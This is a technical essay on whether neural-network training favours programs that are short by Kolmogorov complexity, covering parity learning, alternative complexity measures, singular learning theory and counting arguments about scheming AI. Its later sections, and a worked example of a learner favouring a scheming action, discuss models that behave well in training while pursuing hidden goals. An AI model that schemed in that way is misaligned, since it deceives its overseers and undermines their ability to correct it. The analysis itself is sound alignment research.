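How hard a parity is for gradient descent to learn depends on the number of inputs it uses, in a way that description length doesn't capture. With 2,000 inputs, specifying a parity of three of them takes about 30 bits. Specifying the parity of the other 1,997 takes the same 30 bits plus a short instruction to use the inputs left out. Barak and colleagues prove that, in an idealised network, SGD can learn a parity of three inputs in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the total number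 of inputs. For the parity of 1,997 inputs, the bound in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* limits the expected initial gradient to about 10^-96.

A network can learn larger parities if its training data include intermediate results. If it writes down the running parity after each input bit, each new value depends on only two bits, the previous value and the next input, so a parity of 30 bits becomes 29 easy problems. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if training rewards correct intermediate parities and supplies the correct earlier steps. Without supervision of the intermediate steps, any gradient-based method with finite precision needs many updates. The paper also proves that the transformer can learn efficiently while generating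 the steps itself, if it can check them using extra data.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had found a similar effect with images. Each example consisted of several small pictures of a line, and the label was whether the number of lines sloping one way was even or odd. Networks trained only on this label learned more slowly as the number of pictures grew, and with enough pictures they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received the slope of each line as a training signal did much better in 2,500 steps.

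Intermediate steps make the target function much easier for gradient descent to learn, but they don't change the function, so its Kolmogorov complexity stays the same. Language models train on a lot of text that contains worked reasoning, and they can also write out their own steps, which lets them carry out longer computations than a single pass through the network allows. Small networks' failure to learn 30-bit parity is therefore poor evidence that a language model couldn't learn some short program. Whether it can depends partly on which steps its training text spells out.

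Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, SGD can learn it too, given a network of reasonable size with specially constructed initial weights. These initial weights are the same for every target function in the class, and they make the network emulate the other algorithm while SGD supplies it with one example at a time. Such a network could learn a 30-bit parity by emulating Gaussian elimination.

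The theorem depends on SGD using one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon also prove that gradient descent on the full data, or on large enough batches, can't efficiently learn random parities from any initial weights if the gradients contain a little noise. Averaging over many examples removes the information that an emulated algorithm would need. Ordinary random weights treat all the inputs alike, so the result also implies that noisy gradient descent starting from them can't efficiently learn a typical fixed parity.

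Any theorem that SGD cannot learn parity must therefore restrict the initial weights or the noise. Abbe and Sandon's result doesn't make Kolmogorov complexity a good guide to ordinary training, because someone has to build the learning algorithm into the network first. SGD also still cannot learn functions based on a secure cipher, because no efficient algorithm can. The result is more relevant to pretrained networks, whose weights are far from random and may contain useful procedures for learning.

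### Measures that predict training better

Frequency is one of several other measures of complexity that account for the difficulty of parity. For a function of a single number, the components are waves, and a component's frequency is how rapidly it oscillates. For a function of bits, parities take the place of waves, and a parity's frequency is the number of bits it involves. Every function of bits can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus a weighted sum of parities. For example, AND of two bits is half of (first bit + second bit − parity of both), so its highest frequency is 2.

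Barak et al. cite two 2019 studies, by Cao et al. and Rahaman et al., which found that networks fit low-frequency components before high-frequency ones. Researchers call this spectral bias, and some writers have used it to argue that scheming is unlikely.

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect a similar bias in transformers. They construct a small transformer that computes a weighted sum of ω parities, each over D bits, and prove that its sharpness grows at most on the order of ωD³. Sharpness measures how quickly the error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. They then bound the error of any network that fits the training data with sharpness and weights no larger than their construction's.

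For ten parities of two bits each, among 20 inputs, the version of the bound that includes a measured term gives a meaningful guarantee with 8,192 examples, while the purely theoretical version needs about two billion. The theorem assumes that training finds a network with small weights and low sharpness. Experiments support this assumption, since trained transformers had weights and sharpness roughly a hundred times smaller than the construction's, but the theorem doesn't derive it from gradient descent.

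A function can have low frequency or low Kolmogorov complexity without having both. The parity of all inputs has the highest possible frequency, but a very short program computes it. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 parities of two bits. A weighted sum of all of them, with the sign of each weight chosen at random, has a highest frequency of only 2, but specifying the signs takes about 4,950 bits.

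Another measure is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. A function that copies one input bit has a sensitivity of 1, and the parity of n bits has a sensitivity of n because every flip changes the answer. For functions with two possible outputs, sensitivity equals the average frequency of the function's components, weighted by the squares of their sizes. Lintilhac and Shaikh cite several studies that found biases towards low sensitivity and low frequency in transformers. The results of Valle Pérez and colleagues for random weights suggest similar biases.

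A third measure of a function's complexity is the size of the smallest weights that can compute it. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to deliberately favour functions that need only small weights. For a simple network whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, Mingard's thesis shows that the number of non-zero weights in the first layer equals the length of a logical formula for the network's function.

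The formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning it joins clauses with OR, and each clause joins inputs or their negations with AND. Its length is the total number of inputs and negated inputs it contains. For example, the parity of two bits is "first and not second, or second and not first", which has length 4. A parity of k bits needs 2^(k−1) clauses, each containing all k inputs or their negations, because no clause can cover more than one combination of the k bits.

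Mingard measured how often random weights in this network compute each function of four inputs. Functions with short formulas were generally much more common. But the parity of all four inputs, which has a very short program, has a probability of only about 2 × 10^-11. That is about 750,000 times lower than the average over all 65,536 functions, which is about 1.5 × 10^-5. This contradicts step 2 for this network.

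Mingard then sampled networks with seven inputs that fitted a set of training examples. Without weight decay, the sampler eventually learned parities of up to four bits but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven bits. Weight decay multiplies a function's probability by roughly e^(−λL), where L is the length of the function's shortest formula and λ is the strength of the penalty. It greatly improved the results on the smaller parities. With weight decay, the network learned a four-bit parity perfectly, and its weights encoded the shortest possible formula, which has eight clauses.

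Results for the parity of all seven inputs got worse with more data, and a smaller case shows how this can happen. Suppose the target is the parity of four bits and the training set contains the eight inputs whose first bit is 0. The parity of the other three bits fits these examples perfectly and has a formula of length 12, compared with 32 for the target. A learner that prefers short formulas will choose it and be wrong on all eight remaining inputs. Programs for the two functions have nearly the same length, so Kolmogorov complexity gives little reason to expect this mistake.

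The table below compares the measures for functions of seven inputs. In it, c is a small number of bits that depends on the universal machine and varies slightly between functions. The weight norm is the smallest number of non-zero weights in both layers of Mingard's network.

| Measure | Constant | Copy the first input | Parity of all seven | Random lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | c | c | c | about 128 + c |
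| Highest frequency | 0 | 1 | 7 | usually 7 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 7 | about 3.5 |
| Shortest DNF formula | 0 | 1 | 448 | roughly 128 |
| Weight norm | 0 | 2 | 512 | somewhat over 128 |

The constant function and the copying function are simple by all five measures. Parity is among the simplest functions by Kolmogorov complexity, but it is more complex than a random table by sensitivity, formula length and weight norm. Many familiar functions are simple by every measure, so finding that networks favour them doesn't show which measure matters. This helps to explain why evidence of a bias towards simplicity can seem to support step 2.

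Even the measures that fit training better depend on the network. Musat's theorem, that the smallest weight norm tracks Kolmogorov complexity, applies to networks that reuse the same layer. Such a network can compute parity by processing one bit at a time with the same few weights, whereas Mingard's two-layer network needs hundreds of weights. Mingard also found that ordinary networks with continuous weights learn large parities somewhat more easily than the discrete network does. The weight norm therefore measures how well a function suits an architecture, and a function with a small norm may still be hard to learn.

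Lempel-Ziv complexity, which researchers used in the experiments on random weights, can also rank functions differently than formula length does. Mingard compares a table that repeats the pattern 0100 with one that repeats 01001. Both compress well, and a short program can print either one. The first pattern has length four, so the output depends on only two input bits, and the formula stays the same length as the table grows. The second has length five, which isn't a power of two, so its formula keeps getting longer. Mingard concludes that no single ranking of functions by complexity holds for all learning systems.

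Singular learning theory offers another candidate, the learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the error tolerance shrinks.

### Measures that count computing time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but some variants take it into account. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity counts only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps. Levin complexity adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps then scores 140, and a 130-bit program that runs for 2^5 steps scores 135, so the longer but faster program has the lower score.

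This removes programs that run far too long for a network, such as a billion updates of rule 30. It does not remove parity, because a program can compute the parity of 30 bits in about 30 steps. Measuring a function by the size of the smallest circuit that computes it has the same weakness, since 29 two-input gates can compute the same parity. A cipher also runs quickly once the program contains the key. These measures count the time needed to run a program but not the time needed to find it, which is what makes parity and ciphers hard to learn.

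Finzi and colleagues take a different approach. They consider data drawn at random from some source, and a program that must assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. The best program minimises

program length + expected log loss on the data.

The length of this program is the epiplexity of the source, and the remaining log loss is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that learner.

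Suppose a pseudorandom generator expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. Any particular output has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 128 + c, and the time-bounded version is just as small because the generator is fast. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output nevertheless has a time-bounded entropy of almost a million bits and an epiplexity close to a small constant. A network trained on the output would likewise find nothing to learn. The result requires a random seed, because a short, fast program can contain a fixed seed and predict every bit. Like the gradient bound for parities, it applies to a learner that isn't given which member of a large family produced its data.

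The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is 3.5 million bits. The area is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. They also use a slower method that trains one network on the outputs of another. The slower method usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

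Epiplexity can differ between datasets that have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. A short program can convert between the formats, so their Kolmogorov complexities are almost equal. With enough computing time, the transformers had a higher final loss when the position came first, but they also extracted more structure from the data.

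However, epiplexity is a property of data, whereas arguments about goals compare different ways of fitting the same data. An honest network and a schemer that behaved identically in training would have learned from the same dataset, which has a single epiplexity, so the measure can't rank them. The applications so far reflect this focus on data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses estimates from the loss curve to choose and generate training data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the existing estimates don't naturally provide the easily computed signal for each batch that gradient-based training would need to optimise epiplexity directly.

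No one has established which of these measures, if any, training a large language model keeps small. Finzi and colleagues used transformers to measure epiplexity on natural text, but they were measuring a property of the text. Lintilhac and Shaikh's theorem concerns a simplified transformer with a single attention head, applied to functions of bits. Mingard lists similar limitations for the discrete network, including training methods that don't capture everything about SGD or Adam and sampling that becomes impractical with many inputs. A bias towards low frequency or low sensitivity may well carry over to language models in some form. To apply it to goals, someone would first have to define an input flip or a high frequency when the input is a long conversation and the output is a plan.

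Finzi and colleagues suggest in passing restricting the allowed programs to the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. The resulting complexity measure would exclude large parities and ciphers whenever training can't find them, so it would fit gradient descent much better than Kolmogorov complexity does. But to calculate it for a new goal, we would already need to know whether training can reach a network with that goal.

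## Attempts to derive Solomonoff-style bounds for neural networks

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq derives an error bound that resembles Solomonoff's without choosing a measure of complexity in advance. Bushnaq measures a network by the share of weight space that produces the same behavior. SLT is singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in networks and similar models, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, which studies Kolmogorov complexity.

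### From programs to weights

The derivation starts with a learner whose hypotheses are all the programs exactly T bits long, each with the same starting weight, 2^-T. The learner receives inputs one at a time and assigns a probability to each possible label, 0 or 1, before it sees the correct one. As in Bushnaq's earlier slides, a rule whose shortest program has C bits gets at least 2^-C of the total weight, because the unused bits can take any value. By the argument behind the regret bound, the learner's total log loss is at most C bits more than the rule's. This holds for any inputs, even if their distribution changes along the way.

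Bushnaq makes this learner computable by giving every program a fixed amount of memory and stopping it after a fixed number of steps. The learner loses at most C bits more than any C-bit program that works within those limits. If no fast program predicts the labels well, the learner may not either. Switching to another universal machine adds at most the length of an interpreter to the bound, if the new machine has somewhat more time and memory.

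Bushnaq then replaces the programs with networks. The prior is uniform over a box in weight space, so each weight can take any value in a fixed range with equal probability. Choose any network in the box as a reference. Let V be the share of the box in which a network's log-probabilities stay within ε bits of the reference network's on every possible input. Over N predictions, a Bayesian learner then satisfies

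learner's total loss ≤ reference network's total loss + Nε + log(1/V).

The proof repeats the regret derivation with an integral in place of a sum. Every network in the matching region has a loss at most Nε bits higher than the reference network's. These networks have a total prior weight of V, so the mixture's loss is at most Nε + log(1/V) bits higher than the reference network's.

Suppose the matching networks fill a fraction 2^-1000 of the box. This adds at most 1,000 bits to the learner's total loss, or 0.01 bits per prediction over 100,000 predictions. A tolerance of ε = 0.001 adds at most another 100 bits, or 0.001 per prediction. A smaller tolerance would reduce the second term but increase the first, because it would shrink the matching region. The bound holds for every choice of reference network and tolerance, so we can use the choice that gives the lowest total.

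Unlike standard results in singular learning theory, Bushnaq's bound doesn't assume that training and test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. It therefore covers, for example, a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to label animals indoors. But the matching networks must agree with the reference on every input that might occur, not just on average over the training inputs. This makes V smaller, though excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can make it larger again.

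### Errors that the bound permits

Like the regret bound, this one limits the total loss, not the loss on any single prediction. Bushnaq doesn't discuss the consequences for safety, but a low average loss can include a few confident and serious errors. A bound of 1,000 bits allows fifty predictions in which the learner gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, since each adds about 20 bits to the total. All fifty could occur in the same unusual situation.

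For example, suppose only two kinds of network fit the data after training. Networks that act honestly in every situation fill 2^-1000 of the box, and networks that scheme when they get the chance fill 2^-990. The first time such a chance arises, the learner favours the scheming action by about a thousand to one. If someone then supplies the honest action as the correct label, the learner loses about ten bits and rules out the scheming networks. This loss is well within the allowance, but the harmful action may already have happened.

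The bound also assumes that the learner sees the correct label after every prediction and updates on it. A network whose weights no longer change after deployment could repeat the ten-bit error on every input that triggers it. For new kinds of input, the bound therefore guarantees fast correction only if the learner keeps receiving correct labels and updating on them.

Finally, the theorem concerns exact Bayesian learning. Applying it to SGD also requires step 3, which is roughly accurate for some small networks and badly wrong for others.

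### Whether weights can stand in for programs

Program length doesn't appear in the network bound, and the same proof works for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, such as polynomials. To turn the bound into a version of Solomonoff's guarantee, someone would have to show that functions with short programs take up large shares of weight space.

Bushnaq offers two conjectures about how the bounds relate. The first is that a universal machine with limited time and memory predicts almost as well as a Bayesian network, with an extra term in its bound for describing the network's architecture as a program. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a program can simulate any network to a chosen precision. The second is the converse, that a Bayesian network predicts almost as well as the machine, with an extra term for setting up the machine inside the network. If both were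 true, replacing programs with networks would make little more difference than changing programming languages.

Arguments about goals depend on the converse conjecture, because only it implies that a function with a short program has a large share of weight space. Bushnaq considers it likely false for arbitrary architectures. The tiny network from the first section is a counterexample. AND has a very short program, but no setting of the network's weights computes it, so its share of weight space is zero.

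The conjecture might still hold for architectures that can run programs, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq first expected this ability to be enough, but the proof turned out to be harder. In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq explains that the difficulty comes from neurons that a short program leaves unused. Unlike a program's spare bits, these neurons can interfere with the computation unless something keeps them inactive.

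A very negative bias (the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum) would keep a ReLU neuron's output at zero and leave its other weights almost unconstrained, but the bias itself would be constrained. If half of its possible values keep the neuron at zero, each spare neuron would take one bit to specify, and a thousand of them would reduce the program's share of weight space by a factor of 2^1000. Bushnaq's attempted proofs kept producing bounds in which the program's length is multiplied by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, the bound would allow a 1,000-bit program to take 1,500 bits to specify in the weights and a 2,000-bit program to take 3,000, so the allowed overhead would not be constant.

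These failures don't refute the conjecture, since a cleverer construction might work and Bushnaq had not tried recurrent networks. But without a proof, researchers have to measure the share of weight space that a function fills rather than infer it from the length of a program.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how this kind of volume behaves near a good solution. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, defined so that the volume of weights whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If a network has one weight w and its error is w², the weights within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes this range ten times smaller, so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the same change makes the range only about three times smaller, and λ is 1/4. Flatter minima have lower coefficients, and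 a weight that has no effect on the error adds nothing to λ.

A Bayesian learner trades this flatness off against fit. As the number of examples n grows, it becomes worth matching the data to a precision of about 1/n, which costs λ log n bits. The total cost of a region of weight space is then roughly

n × (average loss per example) + λ log n,

and the learner favours the region with the lowest total.

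Suppose region A has a coefficient of 10, while region B has a coefficient of 60 but predicts better by 0.01 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, B's better fit saves 10 bits, but its higher coefficient adds a penalty of about 500 bits, so the learner strongly favours A. With 100,000 examples, B's fit saves 1,000 bits and the penalty is about 830, so the learner favours B. Such a learner can switch from a crude solution to a more exact one as the number of examples grows.

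When two regions fit the data equally well, the posterior favors the one with the lower coefficient, by a margin that grows with the amount of data. If the coefficients differ by 5, the margin after a million examples is about 100 bits. In Solomonoff induction, by contrast, the odds between two hypotheses that make identical predictions never change. The margin grows here because each region of weight space contains many slightly different functions, and additional data rule out a larger share of them in the region with the higher coefficient. The amount of training data could therefore affect which of two equally good solutions a Bayesian neural network prefers, and a comparison of program lengths would miss this effect.

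### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map, but the theory's main theorems hold for almost any choice of either. For example, a network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of digits predicts well, while a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points will usually predict new points badly. The theory applies equally to both, so it can't explain the difference.

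Skalse supports this with a learner that fits polynomials up to degree four to one training point, (1, 1). The higher coefficients are products of several weights, which is supposed to make x⁴ a more degenerate solution than simpler functions that also fit. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, was unsure which function had the lower learning coefficient here but agreed that someone could construct a model with the property Skalse wanted.

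A model with a single weight has it. Let the learner compute

f(x) = x⁴ + w³(1 − x⁴).

Setting w to 0 gives x⁴, and setting it to 1 gives the constant function 1. Every value of w fits the training point. w can move by up to 0.1 from 0 before w³ changes by more than 0.001, but by only about 0.0003 from 1. Functions close to x⁴ therefore take up about 300 times as much of the weight's range as functions close to the constant, although most people would call the constant simpler. Bushnaq's bound also holds for this model, but has a larger penalty for the constant.

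Skalse calls the theory's guarantee of good generalisation a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because it applies to average performance on problems drawn from the learner's own prior and is only useful if real problems resemble that prior. Skalse also objects that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains generalisation, and so leave unexplained why networks do well with relatively little data.

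In reply, Murfet distinguishes the question of how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering the general question but is far from explaining the success of networks. Its contribution there is to narrow the problem. One of Watanabe's formulas gives the expected error on new data as roughly

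L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is a second coefficient that reflects how much predictions vary among the networks the learner still considers. Someone who wants to explain why networks generalise must then explain why all three numbers are low for networks on real data.

Skalse accepted this description of the gap and agreed that narrowing the problem this way is not trivial. Skalse also conceded that the polynomial example is pathological, and that a low learning coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks. The two sides therefore disagree about little of the mathematics. Both find it plausible that low λ and low complexity usually coincide in networks, but neither derives this from the theory.

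Murfet also explains why the two quantities can differ. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a program from scratch, whereas the learning coefficient measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right. Another commenter goes further, arguing that the complexity of the function has little bearing on a network's learning process, which depends on the error around its current weights. This fits the evidence on parity, where the existence of a short program doesn't help gradient descent find a solution.

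Skalse's own explanation of generalisation is essentially steps 2 and 3. However, Skalse doesn't insist on Kolmogorov complexity and expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small Boolean circuits. The rarity of four-bit parity in Mingard's two-layer network also counts against that suggestion. Skalse is right that an explanation has to come from the parameter-function map, but this doesn't establish which functions the map favours.

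### Deep learning as program synthesis

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) defends the broader hypothesis that training succeeds because it searches for simple programs made of reusable parts. Furman relies mainly on what researchers have found inside trained networks. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using about 30% of the possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, it began to answer new pairs correctly. By then it represented each number as a position on a circle and added the angles using trigonometric identities.

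Furman's other main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers traced its connections and found that a detector for dog heads combines the outputs of detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also uses the same edge detectors for faces, wheels and buildings.

These cases show that training can produce structured procedures rather than lookup tables. They are weaker evidence that it favours the shortest program. In most programming languages, addition modulo 113 takes one short line, and the method with angles takes much more. The angle method may be short when written in the operations available to a transformer, but that is a different measure of length. Furman also notes that weight decay drove the change from memorising to adding in that experiment, so the pressure towards a compact solution came partly from a penalty the researchers chose.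 *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the related point that accurate prediction and strong compression don't establish that a language model weights programs by 2^-length.

Furman identifies two problems that a precise version of the hypothesis would have to solve. Programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so as one network's weights gradually change into another's, there is no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. It is also unclear how gradient descent, which uses only local information, could search efficiently through programs when known approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time. Furman tentatively suggests that the flat directions studied in singular learning theory might define the programs, and that simple programs might lie on the paths to complex ones.

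One commenter objected that a network is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture have the same length. The hypothesis would then have to be about simple functions, not short programs. Furman replied that there is an "effective program" between the weights and the function. Two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms, and further training can change them in different ways. This is a good reason to care about mechanisms, especially when predicting what a network will do in new situations. But nobody has defined an effective program precisely enough to measure its length, so the hypothesis doesn't yet yield a prior to compare with Solomonoff's.

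The same commenter pointed out that architecture and data augmentation matter for generalisation, which suggests that networks need more than a universal preference for simplicity. Another, with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory, expected networks to be about as modular as biological systems, with many odd connections between the parts. This commenter also expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest. Furman thinks there is a good chance that a Bayesian account with random weights in place of random programs is about 80% of the explanation. Furman attributes the rest to learning dynamics, since SGD can't find pseudorandom functions that a Bayesian learner would.

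### Supplying the prior through data or the objective

Researchers can also train a Solomonoff-like predictor without relying on the bias of random weights. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine, limiting program length, running time and output length, and trained networks to predict the outputs. A network that minimises log loss on such data should learn the mixture of programs that generated it. With unlimited data, its predictions converge to a computable version of the universal prior if the network can represent that version and training can find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic.

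In the experiments, large transformers trained on this data transferred what they had learned to other prediction tasks. The largest transformers and recurrent networks matched the optimal predictor when trained on data from a simpler family of sources, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of previous symbols.

Because the prior comes from the data, any architecture that met the two assumptions would converge to the same predictions, whatever functions it computed at random weights. Such an architecture would learn Laplace's rule of succession if it were trained instead on flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Success with data from a universal machine therefore doesn't support step 2. Grau-Moya and colleagues leave the theory of networks' own inductive biases outside the scope of their paper.

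They also show how much freedom remains in the choice of data. Sampling programs from a non-uniform distribution increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137, and they prove that the resulting prior is still universal. Li and Teng calculate how such choices affect the error bound when a network only approximates the mixture. Suppose the network is trained on one universal machine's outputs and tested on another's. If c is the invariance constant between the machines and η is again the network's extra log loss, the bound on its extra error grows as c + 4^c·η. If c is 30 bits, 4^c is about 10^18, so even a tiny η can make the bound useless.

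Adding relevant training data helps a great deal. If a family of tasks is 0.1% of the training mixture and η is 0.01, Li and Teng's bound on the extra squared error for that family is about 28. Raising the share to 10%, with the same η, reduces the bound to about 3. Adding examples of an important behaviour that is rare in training may therefore reduce error more than any general preference for simplicity would.

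The prior can also be built into the training objective. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, consider objectives that add a transformer's description length in bits to its log loss on the labels. They prove that some ways of assigning description lengths to weights are asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the transformer's size and running time grow, the smallest total comes within a constant of the best total any program could achieve.

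The proof constructs weights that make a transformer simulate a universal machine, with the program stored in extra tokens at the start of the input. It then gives each such setting of the weights a description as long as its program, and in the simplest version it gives every other setting a probability of zero. The theorem shows that a transformer can have a Solomonoff-style prior if someone imposes one.

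When Shaw and colleagues instead encode all the weights uniformly, their bound on the description length grows with the size of the network, not the length of the program. The calculation describes one setting of the weights and doesn't add up the volume of all the others that compute the same function, so it doesn't refute Bushnaq's converse conjecture. But it shows why a proof would have to account for every unused weight.

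Shaw and colleagues also tested whether training could find the solutions that such an objective favours. They used a differentiable version of it to train a transformer to compute the parity of a sequence of bits. Starting from random weights, the network fitted the training data perfectly but reached only 60.4% accuracy on sequences outside the training distribution, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training. Weights that the researchers had set by hand reached 100%. Under the objective, the hand-set weights had a description of about 870 bits, against 2.8 million for the weights that training found. Training can therefore fail to find the network with the shortest description even when the objective explicitly favours short descriptions.

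## Counting arguments about learned goals that use a universal prior

A counting argument is an inference that training will probably produce a model with some property because more possible models have it than lack it. In alignment, the property is usually scheming. Proponents argue that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whereas an honest model needs one of very few. The strength of the argument depends on whether one counts functions, programs or settings of a network's weights, because the totals are very different. People brought the universal prior into this debate as a way of counting programs.

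### Hubinger's and Carlsmith's versions

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris to compare three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training. In the analogy, the Christian God wants people to follow the Bible. A Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. A Luther wants to do whatever the Bible asks and studies it to find out what that is. A Pascal cares about something else, such as mathematics, and follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

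The Pascals correspond to schemers. Hubinger counts essentially one Christ, a few more Luthers (since there are several equivalent ways to point to the Bible), and a huge number of Pascals, who can care about anything. It should therefore take fewer bits to pick out some Pascal or other than the one Christ.

Hubinger makes this argument only for a world of "low path dependence", in which similar training runs converge on the same solution whatever happens early on. In the talk, he leans slightly towards thinking we live in such a world, partly because Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling favour similar functions. The argument therefore depends on something like step 3.

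A more concrete version in the same talk divides a model into a world model, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. All three kinds of model need about the same world model and planning procedure, so only their objectives differ in length. Hubinger compares the simplest objective of each kind instead of counting objectives. He argues that under a simplicity prior, the weight of a class's simplest member is usually a good estimate of the weight of the whole class.

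Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two forms of the argument. In the strict counting argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn it with a very wide range of goals about what happens after the training episode ends. There are in this sense "more" schemers, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one. In the weaker, hazy counting argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason training would avoid them.

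Carlsmith finds the hazy form more compelling but admits it is "not especially principled". He puts the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation, and was trained by ordinary pretraining and then reinforcement learning on varied, long tasks. Neither form is stated in terms of programs or bits, but Carlsmith notes that people, including Hubinger, sometimes present the strict form as part of an argument about simplicity.

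### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) construct a parallel to the strict counting argument, this time about overfitting. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on data it hasn't seen. According to the parallel argument, there are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one. Since trained networks usually generalise, Belrose and Pope conclude that this way of reasoning must be flawed.

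The main example is a network that learned to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums, or about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828. Storing one of them as a table would take about 179 megabytes. The training set had 992 problems, and about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of them correctly.

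A function picked at random from that set has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on any given new problem. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. A rough bound puts it below 1 in 10^184,000,000. Yet the trained networks generalised to new problems.

The parody also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, since they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. But according to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, if engineers adjust the initial weights and the learning rate to the width.

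Experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so an inability to represent such functions can't explain why networks generalise. They trained "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5% on the same task while passing close to many of these bad solutions in weight space.

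Belrose and Pope think the parody defeats the hazy argument too, because there also seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit. Carlsmith replied that, before anyone had run the experiments, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability. If we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it is sensible to guess that he ate at a Chinese one. If we then learn that he spent another day playing golf, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, we have little reason to abandon that guess.

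This is a fair defence of the hazy argument as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about Bob. But the argument quickly weakens once we learn what Bob likes to eat, and Carlsmith agrees that evidence about SGD's biases would likewise outweigh any count. Researchers already know a fair amount about those biases. Carlsmith also asks what exactly SGD prefers when it avoids overfitting. If it prefers simplicity, someone still has to work out whether schemers are simple.

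### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agreed that the parody is unsound but thought its mistake was to count functions. In Hubinger's view, a sound argument counts the programs or weight settings that produce the functions, and the universal prior illustrates why. Suppose some data points lie on a line. A vast number of programs compute that line, since a programmer could add comments or other unused text to the shortest one. Counting functions misses this because the line counts only once, while a vast number of functions memorise the points and differ elsewhere.

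For example, suppose a learner sees 20 points on a line, each with a height between 0 and 255 (8 bits), and must predict the heights of 10 more. Its hypotheses are all programs exactly 300 bits long. A program for the line needs 40 bits, and the 260 unused bits can take any value, so 2^260 programs compute the line.

A lookup table needs perhaps 20 bits of code, 160 bits for the 20 known heights and 80 bits for the 10 unknown ones. That leaves 40 bits free, so each table has 2^40 programs. There are 2^80 tables that fit the known points, one for each way of filling in the unknown heights, and together they have 2^120 programs. The tables therefore outnumber the line by 2^80 to 1 as functions, but the line has 2^140 times as many programs as all the tables combined.

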